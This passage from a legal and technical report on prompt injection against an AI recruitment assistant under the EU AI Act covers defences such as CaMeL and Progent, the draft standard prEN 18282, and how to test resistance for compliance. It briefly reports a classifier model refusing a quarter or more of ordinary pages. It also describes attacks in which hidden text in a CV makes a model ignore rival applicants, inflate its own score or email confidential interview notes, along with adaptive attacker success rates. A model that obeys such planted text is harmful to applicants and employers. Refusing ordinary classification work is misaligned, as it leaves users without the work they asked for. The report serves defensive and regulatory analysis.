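
A relatively secure agent can leak more than its twin. An agent might, by design, tell anyone who guesses a password whether the guess is right. If an injection makes it send the whole password, it still counts as relatively secure, because for any two passwords, some guess would have distinguished them.

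Dongol also analyses 25 example agents, and many of the "secure" verdicts cover only the particular attack in the example. In one insecure example, which uses labels like CaMeL's, the agent sends one of two harmless messages depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both messages pass the label check, but the choice between them can reveal private information. In recruitment, an automatic choice between an invitation and a rejection could leak information this way if the model had also read confidential notes. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent such leaks, but Dongol has not yet analysed it.

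The theorem covers only systems that meet its assumptions. For example, every tool call must go through the monitoring software, and the attacker must not see which calls the software refuses. The theorem excludes agents whose model decides each step as it goes, because they have no fixed plan to compare their tool calls with. A provider could cite the proof as evidence only after showing that its product meets Dongol's assumptions.

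### Writing the rules and approving the exceptions

Most system-level defences need someone to decide what the agent may do. For the recruitment assistant, a policy would have to cover who may receive interview notes, whether an external recruitment agency counts as staff, and when the assistant may write to an address that appears only in a CV. The policy has to be strict enough to stop an attacker but loose enough to allow legitimate work.

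Progent reduces this work by having a language model write the rules from the user's request and update them as the task proceeds. Ordinary software then enforces the rules. But the model reads the results of tool calls when it updates the rules, so an attacker could again try to fool it. Progent is also easier to add to a finished product than CaMeL, because it can sit between an existing agent and its tools, while CaMeL requires the provider to rebuild the agent.

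Labels limit harm only if the right data is marked as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these systems normally trust the user's request. If a recruiter copies a paragraph from a cover letter into the request, the system treats any instruction in that paragraph as the recruiter's. They also mention FIDES, another label-based system, which trusts data that someone forgets to label.

In some tasks, untrusted text has to influence what the assistant does, such as when an applicant proposes an interview time and the assistant adds it to a calendar. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem for defences that keep untrusted text away from actions. The usual answer is to ask a person to approve the action, but an attacker can try to deceive that person.

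Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. This is more likely because real attacks are rare. If a recruiter had to approve one action for each of 500 applications a week, and seven CVs in ten thousand contained hidden instructions, the recruiter would face an attack about once every three weeks, among some 1,500 routine approvals.

Approvals also need to be specific. Dongol shows that if a person approves only the use of the email tool, an injected instruction can make the system send a different message first under that approval. Approving the exact recipient and text prevents this, although an attacker who can observe precise timing might still learn something. The recruiter therefore needs to see the real message and address rather than the model's description of them.

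### The score itself

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also apply their patterns to a CV-screening assistant. In the least secure version, one model reads all the CVs together, so one CV can include an instruction to ignore candidates who worked for a particular company. In a safer version, a separate model without tools reads each CV and returns only a score or a few fixed facts, such as years of experience. Other software then ranks the applicants. A doctored CV can no longer change how the system assesses anyone else, but it can still raise its own ranking and displace an honest applicant.

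They compare this remaining weakness to what an applicant could achieve with a particularly good-looking CV. The comparison understates the problem. A recruiter can read and check a claim of ten years' experience, but hidden text can make the model record ten years when the visible CV claims only two.

CaMeL does not solve this. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers explicitly exclude attacks that affect only the text a system produces. In the example of application 4127, a doctored CV could obtain a score of 95 without breaking any rule. The program would run as planned, and the hiring manager would be an authorised recipient. The label would correctly show that the score came from the applicant's CV, but every honest score would be labelled the same way, so a rule that blocked scores with this label would block all of them.

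The provider could make the manipulation harder to hide by having the model extract specific facts and quote the passage that supports each one, instead of asking it for an overall score. Ordinary software could then check that the passages appear in the visible CV and calculate the score using fixed rules. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest linking extracted values to their sources so that users can check them. An attacker would have to corrupt particular facts rather than demand a high score.

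This works best for requirements that software can count or compare, such as a degree or a number of years. It helps much less when the model has to judge whether someone's experience is relevant, which is often the reason for using a language model. For those judgements, protection still depends on how well the model resists injection and on whether a recruiter reads the CV.

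## What do the emerging standards ask for?

The emerging standards mostly require a provider to carry out and document a security process. The most important one for the recruitment assistant is prEN 18282, which is meant to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC sent it out for comment in May 2026, and as a draft it has no legal effect yet. It names prompt injection, which the Act does not, but its public part gives no figure for how often an injection may succeed.

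DIN, Germany's standards body, sells CEN-CENELEC's full draft from €149.80. The free sample ends partway through the definitions and omits most of the requirements. Clauses 5 to 12, which set out what a provider should do, appear in it only as headings with page numbers.

### From circumstances to documentation

The headings follow the order in which a provider would work. The provider would first record the conditions in which the system is used and the assets that need protection. For the recruitment assistant, it would record that strangers supply the CVs and that the model can access a database and an email account.

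The provider then identifies vulnerabilities, such as the model's tendency to obey instructions in a CV, and threats, such as a data thief who sends a doctored CV. It has to link these to each other and to the measures that address them. Next it decides which risks are relevant and which it can accept, chooses its measures and tests them. Finally, it writes the documentation, including the instructions for use. The employer's main duty as a deployer is to follow those instructions.

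CEN-CENELEC define a cybersecurity risk as a combination of the probability of an incident and the size of the loss or disruption. One of their notes, based on a general information security standard, associates this risk with harm "to an organization". That description fits the theft of pricing plans better than the harm to an honest applicant who loses an interview to someone with a doctored CV. The introduction does mention harm to fundamental rights, which covers the applicant, but a provider that worked only from the note could underrate the harm to her.

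The draft's results feed into the wider risk management process that Article 9 of the Act requires, because the draft does not set up its own. A different standard, prEN 18228, is meant to cover that process, but an undated list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité shows that it is also still under development. The most important judgement for prompt injection is how much residual risk is acceptable, and that may therefore depend on two unfinished documents.

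### Five kinds of measure

Article 15(5) requires measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. For each of the five threats the Act lists, from data poisoning to model flaws, the CEN-CENELEC draft has a subsection on each of these five kinds of measure.

The free sample defines detection and control. The table uses the other three aims in their ordinary sense, and its examples illustrate the aims for the recruitment assistant and are not requirements from the draft.

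| Kind of measure | Aim | Example for the recruitment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop the attack from working | Pass on only text that a human reader of the CV could see |
| Detect | Identify an attack or an attempt | Have a second model check each CV for planted instructions |
| Respond | Act on a detected attack | Hold the application and suspend the email tool |
| Resolve | Remove the cause and repair the damage | Delete the doctored file from the searchable database and rescore affected applicants |
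| Control | Limit or contain the consequences over time | Keep the component that reads CVs away from other applicants' records |

The grid suits an attack that nobody can reliably prevent. A provider that only bought a filter would cover prevention or detection and leave the rest of the row empty. Most system-level defences belong in the control column, because CEN-CENELEC define a control as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack.

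The scope of the draft makes this less certain. It covers only AI-specific cybersecurity issues and leaves conventional security to other standards. Restricting what a program may open or send is a conventional measure, and it is also the best protection for the interview notes. If the finished standard leaves permissions to other standards, a provider could follow it closely without limiting the email tool. The draft also has no normative references, so complying with it does not require complying with any other standard.

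Buyers of the full text can check part of this in Annex ZA, which sets out how the standard relates to the legal requirements it aims to cover. This indicates which of them a presumption of conformity could cover.

### Where prompt injection fits

The draft's definitions of direct and indirect prompt injection both require the aim of influencing the system's behaviour "contrary to its intended use". An applicant who writes "please read my portfolio first" is therefore not an attacker, even if the model does as she asks.

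The recruiter who tries to talk the assistant into waiving a qualification is a user of the system, and it was unclear whether a user can be an "unauthorised third party" under Article 15(5). In defining direct injection, CEN-CENELEC note that it mainly affects systems that treat users' input as instructions, so they evidently expect some attackers to be users. This gives some support to a reading of Article 15(5) that includes users, but the legal question remains open because CEN-CENELEC's general definition of AI cybersecurity still refers to "malicious third parties".

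Clause 10.6 covers threats to generative models, including large language models. It is at most about a page long, since it starts on page 35 and the next clause starts on page 36. Data poisoning and model poisoning together take up about five pages. Clause 10.6 is also the only threat section in clause 10 without subsections for the five kinds of measure.

This may be less of a gap than it seems, because other definitions in the draft are wide enough to catch a doctored CV:

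- *Data poisoning* includes tampering with data that a system uses during operation or retrieves from a collection. A doctored CV waiting in a searchable database could qualify, although poisoning normally refers to training data.
- A *model flaw* can be a weakness in a model's architecture or "insufficient constraints on model behaviour". Obeying a stranger's CV fits this easily. Nolte and colleagues had proposed a similarly broad reading of the term in Article 15(5).
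- *Model input theft* is the unauthorised extraction or disclosure of a system's input. Interview notes that the assistant looks up and then emails to an outsider would arguably count.

A provider could find relevant requirements in several places, but it would have to combine them itself, and two providers might combine them differently.

### How objective are the criteria?

According to its scope clause, the standard provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. Providers need such criteria, but the public sample offers little evidence of them. Clause 11.9, on acceptance criteria, shares page 39 with four other headings, so it can't be much longer than a few short paragraphs.

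Even a short clause could set an objective criterion. It could state a maximum attack success rate in one sentence, or set a criterion that isn't a number, such as requiring tests to cover every source of outside text. But one rate for all high-risk systems would make little sense, since the same standard has to serve a CV screener and an AI system that helps to run a power grid. It seems more likely that clause 11.9 requires providers to set and justify their own criteria. If so, the criteria would be objective only in the sense that an inspector could check whether the provider had met the target it chose.

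The third of the draft's four guiding principles recognises that AI security techniques are still evolving and are not equally mature or available for every type of system. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider may use another measure if it can justify the choice in its technical documentation. The fourth principle accepts that some risk will always remain and aims for proportionate mitigation "in line with the state of the art".

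Under Principle 3, the assistant's provider could argue that a design like CaMeL is not reasonably attainable for its product, and document a simpler one that separates reading CVs from sending email. CaMeL, which fixes an agent's program before any model reads untrusted text, stopped nearly all attacks in tests but left many ordinary tasks unfinished. The provider probably could not also cite a small budget, because the principle refers to types of systems and contexts, not to the finances of individual companies. This matches Schmitz's view that availability is an objective question.

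Principle 4 is circular. The AI Act requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and they look to the standard to find out what that is, but the standard refers them back to the state of the art. This is harmless if clauses 10 and 11 are detailed enough to resolve the circularity. For prompt injection, whether they are depends heavily on that one page.

### After the enquiry

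The enquiry in Germany closed on 15 July 2026. A catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 draft gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date and marks the standard as not harmonised.

It had not become harmonised by the autumn. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one harmonised standard under the Act, with all the others still in development. According to the update, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed both dates.

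EN 18286, on quality management, is the only finished standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering how an organisation that provides AI systems defines, implements and maintains a quality management system. It came out in July 2026 but gained legal effect only on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, as Digital Policy Alert records. The assistant's provider can therefore now obtain a presumption of conformity for its quality management but not for its product's security. If prEN 18282 appears in January and takes as long to be cited, it would gain legal effect around the end of March 2027, about eight months before the rules for recruitment systems apply.

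Publishing the standards faster can delay corrections to them. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional shortcut for AI standards. If the enquiry goes well, the standard skips its final vote, and the comments received are held for the next version. If this happens with prEN 18282, an objection made in June 2026 that clause 10.6 was too thin would not change the first edition, even if everyone agreed with it.

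Outsiders also find it hard to follow the work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked on 27 November to make the process more transparent. In a 2024 toy safety case, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. That ruling does not give access to drafts, so for now the people whose CVs the assistant will score have to pay to learn what protection CEN-CENELEC propose.

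### Other standards and guidance

Providers can already consult several other documents, but none gives a presumption of conformity with Article 15 or sets a maximum success rate for prompt injection.

| Document | What it mainly specifies | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | A process, with measures for each threat | None yet; presumption of conformity with Article 15(5) if cited |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline measures and processes | Voluntary; possible evidence of the state of the art |
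| Code of practice for general-purpose AI, security measures | A security goal, with measures to reach it | Voluntary; helps signatories show compliance with Article 55 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on threats and possible measures | Voluntary |
| NIST control overlays | Measures selected from a catalogue | Voluntary for companies |

ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, announced EN 304 223 in January 2026. It is based on a voluntary code that the UK government published a year earlier, and its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. For the recruitment assistant, the most useful requirement is that an AI system should have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and that someone should assess the risk of granting them. An inspector could check this by comparing the assistant's tools with its tasks.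 EN 304 223 is a finished European standard, but that does not make it a harmonised one. A court could still cite it against a provider that gave its assistant unlimited access to email in 2027, because the standard had already recommended limiting permissions.

The security measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models are mainly meant to keep outsiders and disloyal staff from stealing the model, and they would not protect against a doctored CV. A developer that signs the code must set a security goal that names the kinds of attackers it intends to withstand, and then take measures to meet that goal. The recommended measures include encryption and strict access controls.

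The code's wording is still a useful example. Like Principle 3 of prEN 18282, it lets a company replace a listed measure, but the replacement must achieve the same objective, while Principle 3 as worded requires only a justification. The code's stricter rule would suit prompt injection better, because a provider would have to explain how its alternative protects the interview notes, not just why the listed measure was inconvenient. European Parliament Research adds that the Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, so the code remains the main practical tool for their developers.

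ISO/IEC 27090 is international guidance on security threats to AI systems. It contains recommendations but no requirements that a product could pass or fail. It may still shape European law indirectly, because CEN-CENELEC adapted its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from the ISO/IEC draft.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a set of "control overlays" for AI systems in August 2025. Federal agencies secure their own systems using NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts that catalogue to a particular kind of use. The proposal includes overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. In January 2026, NIST also asked the public how to secure agents and named indirect prompt injection as one of the risks. Of all these approaches, the overlays come closest to a list of things to install or configure. They are not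 legally binding in the EU, but a provider that sells in both markets may find it easier to start from their list than from an open-ended process.

The Commission could fill some of the gaps. Article 96 of the AI Act requires it to develop guidelines on applying the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which would include cybersecurity. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover which systems count as high-risk, not how secure they must be. Article 15(2) also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. It names accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, which at best falls under "any other relevant performance metrics".

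The European Commission's July 2026 *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* adds little for the assistant's provider. Its actions for the last quarter of 2026, as listed by the European Outdoor Group, a trade association, include training for professionals in using AI for cybersecurity and a competition to help European companies expand AI-powered security products. Both are about defending networks with AI rather than defending AI products from the text they read. In a communication that appears to contain the plan's text, the European Commission (2026) describes existing EU legislation as a solid framework that can withstand changes in technology and threats if implemented effectively, but effective implementation is missing for prompt injection.

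### Should a standard prescribe a process?

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that process-based rules, which require companies to plan and manage their own risks, work best where the companies differ widely and the authorities cannot easily measure the results. Both conditions hold for language model systems. A CV screener and a medical assistant need different protection, and the measured success rate of a prompt injection depends on who attacks and how often.

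A standard that requires a process also goes out of date slowly, which addresses the concern behind Principle 3. A standard written in 2024 might have prescribed spotlighting, the technique of marking untrusted text. By late 2025, Nasr and colleagues had shown that adaptive attackers could beat it more than 95% of the time, but providers would have had to keep using it for the years it took standards bodies to revise the standard. A requirement to identify current threats and choose suitable measures would not have needed revision.

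The objection is that a well-documented weak system may pass. Ari Waldman made this argument about American privacy law in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He described how companies create policies, assessments and audit trails that symbolize compliance and can come to replace actual protection of users. The same mechanism applies easily to AI security.

The assistant's provider could list prompt injection as a threat, buy a popular filter, test it on a fixed set of old attacks, meet its own target and write everything down. It would then have a document for every heading in prEN 18282, but a patient attacker could still steal the interview notes. For recruitment systems, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, so no independent body has to read those documents before the product goes on sale.

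Whether this provider would meet the finished standard depends largely on two short clauses. Clause 11.5.4 covers what testers should assume an attacker knows, and could rule out tests that use only old attacks. Clause 11.9 covers acceptance criteria. If both leave these choices to the provider, Waldman's worry is justified.

The argument about ageing is much stronger for filters and training methods than for system design. For example, a standard could require that text from a stranger cannot cause a system to send personal data to an outside address without a person's approval. This requirement does not depend on a particular product or on how well a model resists injection, so it would have made sense in 2023 and would still make sense after the next few generations of models. A standard could set a few fixed limits like this one and leave the rest to a documented process. Such limits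 would protect the interview notes but not the score.

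## How could resistance to prompt injection be tested for compliance?

A passed test means little without a description of who attacked the language model system, how often and with what aim. Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. EU law sets no pass mark, so the provider chooses the thresholds, which must suit the system's purpose.

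### What a test result has to state

A claim such as "blocks 99% of prompt injections" leaves out nearly everything an inspector would need to know. A useful result would include at least six things.

| What to state | Example for the recruitment assistant |
|---|---|
| The attacker's goal | Get another applicant's interview notes sent to an outside address |
| The attacker's knowledge | Owns a copy of the product and knows which filter it uses |
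| The number of attempts | Up to 100 CVs, each revised after the last one failed |
| The system version | The model, prompts, filters, tools and permissions as sold |
| The harm counted as success | Any text from the notes leaves the system |
| The effect on normal use | The share of honest CVs held back and of ordinary tasks completed |

Attack success rates can differ several-fold depending on the attacker's goal. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked seven AI agents that browse the web, revising each injection over up to 64 attempts. Against Claude Sonnet 5, they succeeded in 41% of tasks where the goal was only to change the agent's answer, but in 8% of tasks where the agent had to change something in an application. Inflating a score only requires changing the agent's answer, while emailing interview notes requires an action, so a single combined rate would hide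 how much easier it might be to inflate the score.

Tests that use only obviously harmful goals can also mislead, because a model may recognise theft yet still follow instructions from untrusted sources. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, therefore built 100 scenarios with harmless goals. In one, text in a tutoring booking tries to make the agent record someone's vital signs. An injected demand for a high score looks just as harmless.

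A test's result also depends on how the tester judges success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, studied jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, but researchers measure both by attack success rate. One attack translated harmful requests into less common languages. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a check that only looked for refusals, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that judged the content of the answers. In many of the supposed successes, the model had only translated the request back into English. For the theft of interview notes, a tester can avoid this problem by checking which emails the assistant sent.

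The test also has to cover the product as sold. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections outside the model when they tested Google's Gemini, so their results apply more to the model than to any finished product. The file format can also matter. In *BrowseSafe++*, models missed more attacks of some types when they read a web page as Markdown, a simple text format. A provider should therefore test its product with real CV files, processed by its own text extraction.

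Testing only whether the model recognises injections is also not enough. Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it as an attack when asked separately.

Finally, the tester should report the false alarm rate and explain how refusals were counted. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify between 25% and 30% of the pages in *BrowseSafe++*. Its false alarm rate on HTML pages was 6.5% excluding refusals and 23.6% counting them as alarms.

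### Why a fixed list overstates security

Most of the injections in *BrowseSafe++* came from real websites. When Chen and colleagues replayed them unchanged, the injections succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. After the researchers' software revised them using the agents' responses, they succeeded in 31% to 95%.

A fixed list of attacks can only contain those that someone has already thought of. Developers can train their models and filters on those attacks, while an attacker can try others. *AutoPI* (2026) says that a fixed set measures robustness to a "frozen distribution", which a real attacker has no reason to stay within.

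Attacks written by skilled people also become a fixed list once testers reuse them. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks reused from a public competition run by Gray Swan now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then attacked several models with a swarm of AI agents that shared notes and scores while searching for better injections. The swarm still reliably succeeded against models that had seemed robust, and every model became less resistant as the attacking agents became more capable.

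An inspector needs a strong attacker that anyone can reuse, but most researchers keep their adaptive attackers private to prevent misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one open-source attacker they could reproduce, and it rarely succeeded even against older models. An authority that relied on public tools could easily pass a weak product.

If a system fails a test based on a fixed list of known injections, that is still good evidence of non-compliance. When an injection published a year ago still works, the provider could have found the weakness with little effort.

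### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To keep that chance below 5%, the provider would need to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

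Repeating a request can matter even if the attacker doesn't change it. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, an older open model, 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When they made each request once, their language model judge classified none of the answers as harmful. When they made each request 100 times, it classified at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests.

A test in which every prompt injection attempt fails can only put an upper bound on the true success rate. Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Higher rates would make it even less likely, so 1% is the 95% upper confidence bound. This bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of failed attempts.

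A provider whose system resists 300 attempts therefore cannot rule out a success rate high enough that a persistent attacker would probably get in. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 2,000, the system would have to resist around 6,000 attempts in a row. The attempts would also have to be independent. Running ten doctored CVs thirty times each is not 300 independent attempts, because an eleventh CV might work every time.

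Both calculations assume that *p* stays the same, but an attacker who learns from each failure can raise it. Also, 300 failures with one kind of attack are little evidence about a kind nobody tried. Nguyen and colleagues add that the formula may not fit requests that differ in difficulty. The *BrowseSafe++* results show how far off the formula can be. The third column below gives the result of applying the formula to the success rate of the original injections.

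| Model | Original injection | Formula's prediction for 64 attempts | Measured, up to 64 adapted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |

The formula greatly underestimated the risk for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2, where revising the injections helped the attacker a lot. It overestimated the risk for Sonnet 5, probably because many tasks resisted every version. Sonnet 5 looked like the weakest of the three on the first attempt but was the strongest over repeated attempts. A tester should therefore measure the success rate at several numbers of attempts, as *AutoPI* does, rather than calculate it from the first attempt.

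### Three ways to write an acceptance criterion

A regulator or standards body could turn such measurements into a pass mark in at least three ways.

| Criterion | Example | Main weakness | How a provider could tune to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum success rate | At most 1% of test attacks succeed | The rate depends on the test | Train on similar attacks or pick a lenient judge |
| Required measures | The component that reads CVs cannot send email | A measure may be present but ineffective, and lists go out of date | Install the weakest product that fits the description |
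| Resistance to stated effort | An expert with a month and a copy of the product fails | Effort is hard to measure and gets cheaper | Prepare for the testers' known methods |

#### A maximum success rate

A maximum rate is the easiest criterion to state, and it fits the wording of Article 9(8), but small changes to a test can change who passes. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the number of responses allowed and how one attack searched for a jailbreak, that attack went from 32 percentage points ahead of another to 50 points behind. Nolte and colleagues note that a model may appear more robust under some accuracy metrics than others. They suggest research into "robustness hacking", by analogy with choosing favourable metrics for fairness.

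A provider can tune its system to a test without being dishonest. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector on 29,500 pairs of pages from their collection and tested it on another 9,175. It beat every general-purpose model they tried, but some of its lead may come from training on pages similar to those in the test. If a provider trained a filter this way, the filter's score would be a poor guide to how well it handles attacks from other sources. An assessor could reduce the problem by keeping the test attacks secret and replacing them regularly.

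Someone also has to decide what rate of successful attacks is acceptable. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) that acceptance thresholds for accuracy involve value judgements about which errors and risks are tolerable. The same is true of thresholds for prompt injection. A 1% chance of an inflated score may be tolerable when a recruiter reads every shortlisted CV, but a 1% chance of leaking everyone's interview notes probably isn't.

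#### A required set of measures

Required measures work best when ordinary software enforces them. A tester could replace the assistant's language model with a script that follows every injected instruction, then check whether the email software still blocks notes to a stranger. A sound restriction holds however the attacker words the CV, so the tester does not have to estimate how often attacks succeed. The software could still contain bugs, but testers have long experience finding them.

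The presence of an injection filter, or of model training against injection, is weak evidence that a system resists attacks. Both a good filter and a nearly useless one would satisfy a rule that only required an injection filter.

#### Resistance to an attacker of stated effort

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, offer a model for the third approach. Evaluators look for attacks and rate the *attack potential* each one requires. In version 3.1 of the evaluation method, they add up points for five factors: the time needed and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it, and equipment. Harder attacks score higher. To reach even the lowest level of resistance, a product must have no exploitable attack that scores below 10.

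Suppose a data thief buys a copy of the recruitment assistant and finds a working injection within a week. The attack scores 1 point for taking a week and 3 for requiring a proficient attacker. It scores nothing for using public knowledge, unlimited access and an ordinary computer, so the total is 4 and the assistant fails. If the attack had taken an expert a month, it would have scored 10 and the assistant could have reached the lowest level.

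This approach suits prompt injection because it accounts for attackers who adapt. But the points are based on expertise being scarce, and the swarm in Kurakin and colleagues' tests suggests that capable AI agents can supply it. An attack that needs an expert this year might be possible next year for anyone with a subscription to such an agent. The rating also depends on the evaluators' skill, since a weaker team will find fewer attacks. The method would also need a rule for injections that work only occasionally, a kind of attack that is unusual in conventional software.

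A criterion for language model systems could make the attacker's effort easier to repeat by specifying the attacking model, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the information available to the attacker. It could then set a maximum success rate for that effort. This would be more informative than a rate alone, but the standards body would have to update the attacker regularly.

### When to test again

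Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 43* adds that, for systems that continue to learn after sale, changes the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

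A new language model in the recruitment assistant could easily affect compliance, but the provider can only find out by testing it. The provider would therefore have to test the model before deciding whether the law requires a new assessment. It could also plan for model updates in the initial assessment and specify the tests each new model must pass. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the provider should ask for a fixed version or advance notice of changes, since the supplier might otherwise change the model after it has been tested.

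New tools and data sources call for new tests even if the model stays the same. If the assistant gains access to recruiters' calendars, a doctored CV could cause harm in a new way. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026), which covers automated testing, likewise recommends repeating attack tests, especially after structural changes to an application. It also warns that a success rate may not be reproducible from one session to the next, so a small difference between two versions may be due to chance.

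A new attack does not modify the system, so it does not trigger a new conformity assessment. The provider still has to respond, because Article 9 requires continuous risk management and Article 15(1) requires systems to perform "consistently" in cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act does not define "consistently" or specify how to measure it. A fixed level of security is also a poor aim, because a system could give the same test results every month while becoming easier to break into as attacks improve.

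Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for recruitment systems apply. A provider could sensibly run a fixed list of known attacks after every update, because this takes little effort and quickly reveals new faults. It could repeat the full adaptive test after larger changes and whenever researchers publish a significantly better attack method.

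### Who carries out the assessment

For recruitment systems and most other uses listed in Annex III, the provider assesses its own product under a procedure called internal control, so no outsider has to attack the system before sale. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps, in which the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the product meets the requirements, and checks that its development process matches that documentation.

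Among the systems listed in Annex III, outside assessors (*notified bodies*) assess only some biometric systems, mainly when the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. Their procedure includes later surveillance of the provider and additional tests of the system. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, regard such surveillance as crucial because a single inspection is inconclusive for a system whose behaviour may change or is hard to predict. They argue that assessors must also examine how the organisation deals with unexpected events. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which supervises outside assessors, so they may be inclined to value outside assessment. But their argument fits prompt injection well, because the attacks on an unchanged product change over time.

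Jacobs and colleagues also worried that the Commission's proposed amendment would let assessors check only the organisation, and not the system itself, for AI products that follow their own sector's procedures, such as medical devices. The version that the European Union adopted in July 2026 avoids this because it adds an assessment of the quality management system but keeps the provisions on examining and testing the product.

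Outside assessment would not guarantee a good test. Jacobs and colleagues mention the criticism that private assessors have contracts with the companies they assess. An assessor without skilled attackers could also pass a system that a patient applicant could manipulate. Still, an outsider has less reason than the company does to choose an easy test. The Commission can extend outside assessment to recruitment systems through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, if it finds self-assessment inadequate and there are enough capable assessors.

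Until then, the authority that supervises products already on the market may be the first to check the recruitment assistant independently. This will usually be a national authority, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible if the same company or group develops both the assistant and its general-purpose model. The AI Office can order access to a system and appoint independent experts, so it could have them attack a product under conditions the provider did not choose.

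### The benchmarks foreseen in Article 15(2)

Official benchmarks would make providers' results easier to compare. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage their development by working with bodies such as metrology authorities, which normally oversee weights and measures. The Commission does not have to produce any benchmarks itself or meet a deadline. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote that it was uncertain whether anyone was developing these benchmarks or what form they would take.

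Official work on testing is further along for general-purpose models than for high-risk systems. MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* reports that the Commission's research arm has published six studies with methods and benchmarks that could shape enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how the Commission evaluates these models, including how it gets access to them and appoints independent experts (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). These methods might later help test high-risk systems, but testing a model alone would miss the recruitment assistant's permissions and filters.

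A published list of prompt injection attacks becomes easier to pass as developers train on it, so it cannot serve as a fixed standard the way a kilogram can. An Article 15(2) benchmark would stay useful for longer if it specified a test procedure, including the attacker's resources, the number of attempts and how to judge success, and had testers generate new attacks each time.

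## What would the duty require of a particular system?

A recruitment assistant that only scores CVs could probably meet the duty with measures already on the market. If it also reads confidential records, its provider would have to restrict what it can open and display. If it also sends emails that nobody checks, the provider would have to redesign it, because cheap and well-known measures would prevent the worst harm.

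No court or regulator has ranked defences against prompt injection by legal level, so the ranking and the three verdicts come from this report's own application of the *Kalkar* test. They describe the position in December 2026, a year before Article 15 of the AI Act applies to recruitment systems.

### What developers already sell

A measure has to be on the market to count as state of the art. The companies behind the main browser, email and coding agents have published descriptions of their protections. These descriptions are good evidence of which protections are available, but weaker evidence of how well they work.

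Microsoft (2025) separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Its main probabilistic product is Prompt Shields, a classifier that detects prompt injections and that other companies can connect to their own software. In 2025 Microsoft announced that it was adding spotlighting to Prompt Shields. The deterministic defences include fine-grained permissions and blocks on known ways of leaking data. In Outlook, Microsoft's Copilot assistant can draft an email, but the user must approve and send it.

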